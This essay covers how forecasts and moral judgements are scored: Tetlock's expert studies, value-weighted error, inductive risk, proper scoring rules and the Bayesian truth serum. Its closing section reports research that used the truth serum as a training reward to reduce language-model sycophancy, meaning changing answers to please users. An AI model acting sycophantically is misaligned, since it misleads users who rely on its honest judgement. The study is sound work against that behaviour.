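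As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock usually gave an expert three possible outcomes and asked them to rate how likely each was from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might fall in one of three ranges. The average expert did barely better than random guessing and much worse than good statistical models. But "foxes", who drew on many ideas and criticised their own, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

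### The right mistake

Experts whose forecasts had failed often denied that they had been wrong in any way that mattered. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), Long Now's summary of a talk by Tetlock, gives one excuse as "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* lists six others, including bad luck, bad timing and an unlikely outside shock. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by only 19 per cent of the amount that Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) required, while foxes changed theirs by 59 per cent.

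The "right mistake" defence, unlike an appeal to bad luck, depends on values. An expert who exaggerated the chance of a Soviet attack might say that underestimating it would have been far worse. That could be a good reason for a government to prepare for an attack, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate.

An evaluator can still build the expert's values into the score. Suppose one expert gives each of four countries a 50 per cent chance of famine, another gives each 25 per cent, and one country has a famine. A common score is the squared error, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the famine happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows each expert's average error, so lower is better. In the second and third rows, the evaluator multiplies the error for the country that had the famine by a weight.

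| Weight on the famine that happened | Expert who said 50% | Expert who said 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Adjusting for values can reverse a ranking. The second expert ranks higher if both kinds of error count equally, but the first ranks higher if failing to foresee a famine counts three times as much as a false alarm.

In Tetlock's study it didn't. LeCompte reports that extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, and no logical correction made up for the accuracy hedgehogs lost this way. Tetlock tried other adjustments too:

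- He allowed for disputes over what had actually happened. Hedgehogs and foxes challenged his account about equally often, so this didn't help hedgehogs catch up.
- He allowed for some questions being harder than others, which helped both groups.
- He gave extra credit for being right with a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. Hedgehogs made more of these forecasts, but they were wrong too often for any reasonable bonus to make up the difference.
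- He gave partial credit for near misses. This helped hedgehogs most, because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap.

These checks make it hard to blame the hedgehogs' poor results on Tetlock's own values. But they compare groups, so an individual expert could still have moved up or down. Deciding which credits are "implausibly large" also takes judgement. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (1998), Tetlock found that experts readily accepted stories that history nearly went another way when those stories protected their forecasts. He acknowledged that one observer might see this as an excuse and another as a proper respect for chance.

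Researchers who score value forecasts could copy this method by recalculating the ranking under every error weighting that somebody would seriously defend. They could also publish the weighting at which the ranking reverses, which is a ratio of 1.8 in the famine example. Readers who think a missed famine is ten times worse than a false alarm would then know which expert to prefer.

### One belief, two numbers

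Values can also affect the number a forecaster gives. Suppose a caterer in the invented country has to order meals for a conference and asks a forecaster what percentage of the guests will refuse meat. The forecaster thinks every figure from 40 to 60 is equally likely. If her forecast is too low, some guests go hungry, and each missing meal costs the caterer three times as much as a wasted one.

If she reports r, the expected cost is:

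- for guessing too high: (r − 40)² / 40
- for guessing too low: 3 × (60 − r)² / 40

The expected cost is lowest when r − 40 = 3 × (60 − r), which gives r = 55. It is then 7.5, compared with 10 for a report of 50. At 55, the forecast has a 75 per cent chance of being too high and a 25 per cent chance of being too low, which offsets the three-to-one costs. If the costs were reversed, making waste the more expensive mistake, the best report would be 45.

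Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore give figures ten points apart. If 56 per cent of the guests refused meat, an evaluator who used absolute error, as Ghenis did, would record errors of 1 and 11 points. He might conclude that the first forecaster knew more about the guests, when she had only been told to worry about guests going hungry.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk brings values into science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

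Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide how to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that 70 per cent is the right figure.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Even if the pathologists reported only a probability, it would already depend on those decisions.

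Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence is enough but can't serve as evidence themselves. This seems the right answer to the experts who defended their wrong forecasts as "the right mistake". The horror of famine is a good reason to send grain when the chance of famine is 25 per cent, but it isn't a reason to believe that the chance is 50 per cent.

The same trade-off affects moral benchmarks. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compares language models with people at detecting moral values in more than 100,000 texts. The researchers model how annotators disagree instead of assuming that each text has a single right label. They find that the language models miss far fewer moral values than people do but produce slightly more false positives. The models do about as well as the best annotators on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the success rate on texts that express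 a value and the rate on texts that don't. That weighting may suit a general comparison, but a moderator who has to read every flagged text might prefer the annotators.

### Asking only for belief

A proper scoring rule is a scoring formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. Squared error is one example. If she believes the chance of an event is q and reports p, her expected error is:

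q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. If she believes the chance is 70 per cent, she expects an error of 0.21 if she reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if she reports 50 per cent and 0.30 if she reports 100 per cent.

Absolute error lacks this property when the forecast is a probability. The same forecaster would expect an error of 0.42 if she honestly reported 70 per cent, but only 0.30 if she claimed to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

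Weighting errors by the harm they cause also stops a proper scoring rule from rewarding honest forecasts. If errors count three times as much when a famine happens, an expert who believes the chance is 25 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting 50 per cent. Evaluators can safely apply such weights afterwards as a check, but if they announce them in advance, they should expect the forecasts to change.

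The caterer's forecaster can avoid the problem by reporting her whole range instead of one number. The caterer can then work out the 55 himself, and someone for whom the opposite error is worse can get 45 from the same forecast. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. It keeps the consequences of error out of the stated belief, but it doesn't fully answer Rudner and Douglas, since somebody still has to choose the question and decide what counts as refusing meat.

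People don't always report their true beliefs under proper scoring rules, even though the mathematics predicts that they will. *Lossed in translation* examines how this can happen when people mind losing more than they enjoy winning. Someone who fears a very bad score can report 50 per cent, which guarantees a squared error of 0.25. The researchers tested a modified rule on 183 students in Amsterdam and found that it led to more truthful reports.

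### A score without an answer key

Proper scoring rules need an outcome. When there isn't one, researchers can instead check whether a person judges similar cases alike and distinguishes between different ones. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) call such checks "silver standards" in *How generalizable is good judgment?* But a committed Spartan could pass both tests, so passing them doesn't show that a person's values are correct.

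In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different approach, the Bayesian truth serum, for questions about opinions, tastes and private behaviour. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. Her score for the question is:

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer she gave, and x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it. yⱼ is the share she predicted for answer j, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k (average the logarithms, then convert back). The first part, the information score, is positive if her answer was more common than people predicted. The second part is a proper scoring rule for her predictions, and it reaches its maximum of zero if they are exactly right.

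Suppose everyone predicts that 25 per cent will call a practice wrong, but 40 per cent do. The answer "wrong" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The answer "not wrong" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, even though more people chose it. Everyone also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction. The group's scores add up to zero, as they always do with this version of the formula.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that this should encourage honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose that people who think the practice is wrong predict that 35 per cent will say so, while the rest predict 20 per cent. If 40 per cent of people are in the first group, the geometric mean of the predictions is again 25. A person who predicts 35 knows that many others will predict less,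 so she expects the average prediction to be too low and her own view to prove surprisingly common. A person in the other group expects the same of his own view.

The table shows the information score each side would expect from each answer if it treated its own prediction as exact and knew the other side's prediction.

| Honest opinion | Expected score for "wrong" | Expected score for "not wrong" |
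|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Not wrong | −0.11 | 0.04 |

Both people do best by answering honestly, even though only one of the answers will turn out to be surprisingly common. The person who says "wrong" expects to be outnumbered but still has no reason to hide her view. If the evaluator rewarded the most popular answer, as benchmarks that score against a majority label do, she would do better to lie.

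The argument relies on several assumptions:

- People start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and revise them correctly in the light of their own view. People with the same opinion should therefore make the same predictions.
- People with different opinions make different predictions. If everybody really predicted 25 per cent, as in the simple example, nobody's own view would tell her anything about other people's.
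- The sample is so large that one person's answers hardly affect the totals.
- Each person expects the others to answer honestly.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets all of these conditions. For example, people with the same opinion make quite different predictions. The theory also allows stable outcomes in which people don't tell the truth. So it takes experiments to find out whether the method works well enough.

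### Testing the serum

To detect lying, Weaver and Prelec asked 133 participants which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up. The researchers told some participants that a scoring system would reward honesty and that the top third of scorers would earn $25. Among the others, a random third received $25. Half of each group also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

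| Group | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 58% | 20% |
| Paid per item | 71% | 42% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% |
| Truth serum, and paid per item | 57% | 14% |

The truth serum reduced false claims without much effect on true ones, and it removed the temptation to lie for the 10 cents. It also penalised false claims, although the formula had no information about which items were real. In the group with only the truth serum, claiming to know an invented item earned an average information score of −0.99, and not claiming to know it earned 0.34. But in the group that was only paid per item, false claims would have earned 0.23. As the last assumption implies, the formula can reward false claims when enough people make them.

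Participants might have been honest only because the researchers told them that honesty paid. So in a later experiment, 27 people saw what each answer earned but got no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to know 19 per cent of the invented items, compared with 24 per cent in an earlier control group and 13 per cent with the full treatment. They also made fewer false claims as the survey went on. The payments alone seem to have had some effect, though the group was small.

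A much larger test is harder to interpret. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 per cent tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43 per cent, and the 1,822 in the truth serum group reported 47. But the truth serum group never saw any scores, only a warning that an algorithm would assess their honesty. The theory also doesn't fit coin flips very well, because one person's result is no evidence of anyone else's. The warning may explain most of the difference between the groups. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the scores made no significant difference to the individual rolls they reported.

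The method seems to suit moral surveys better than coins, since people do use their own opinions to guess what others think. Researchers have used it to estimate how many scientists engage in questionable research practices, which few people like to admit. It might also help to show whether respondents tell an interviewer what they really think about same-sex relations. It would help less in a country where the police punish certain answers, because a $25 bonus wouldn't outweigh the risk of arrest. It also couldn't recover the choice of an unconscious patient, who can't fill in a survey.

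### Honest answers that may be false

Paying people to be honest can't correct mistakes they don't know they are making. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 54 per cent of participants under the truth serum still claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term in language arts. The researchers think that many had confused it with "interjection" and sincerely believed it was real. The answer key also wrongly listed "capacitance", a standard term in electronics, as invented.

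The same is true of moral mistakes. Suppose a survey in 1700 found that 80 per cent of people thought slavery acceptable, when respondents had predicted 70. That answer would score 0.13, and an honest abolitionist's answer would score −0.41. The formula uses only answers and predictions, so the scores don't measure whether slavery was acceptable. A newspaper could reverse them by convincing everyone that 90 per cent approved. The abolitionist's answer would then score 0.69, although nobody had changed their mind about slavery.

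Prelec and two colleagues developed a related method for finding true answers, which picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Most people may think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others get it wrong. The correct answer can then be surprisingly popular even if only a minority give it. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* lists projects on chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, where researchers can eventually find out who was right. On a moral question, they would have to assume that the people who are right also best understand everyone else's opinions, but a well-informed minority of bigots could understand those opinions just as well.

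Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied the truth serum to language models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a model answer the same true/false question many times and, each time, predict how its other answers would divide between true and false. They then trained it with the truth serum score as the reward, without giving it any correct answers. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

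It is less clear that the theory of honest reporting explains the result, because a different method that gives higher scores to rare answers but doesn't ask for predictions also worked. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers explains the result, but they call this a conjecture because they compared only four methods on one dataset.

They also point out that the reward tracks the model's own belief rather than the correct answer. Accuracy can improve when the model already tends to know the answer and abandons it only to please the user. They cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who warn that pooling answers by something like a vote can amplify shared misconceptions. On a moral question, a model trained this way might stand by a sound judgement when a user pressed it to agree with something cruel, but it might also stand by a prejudice it had picked up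 from its training text.
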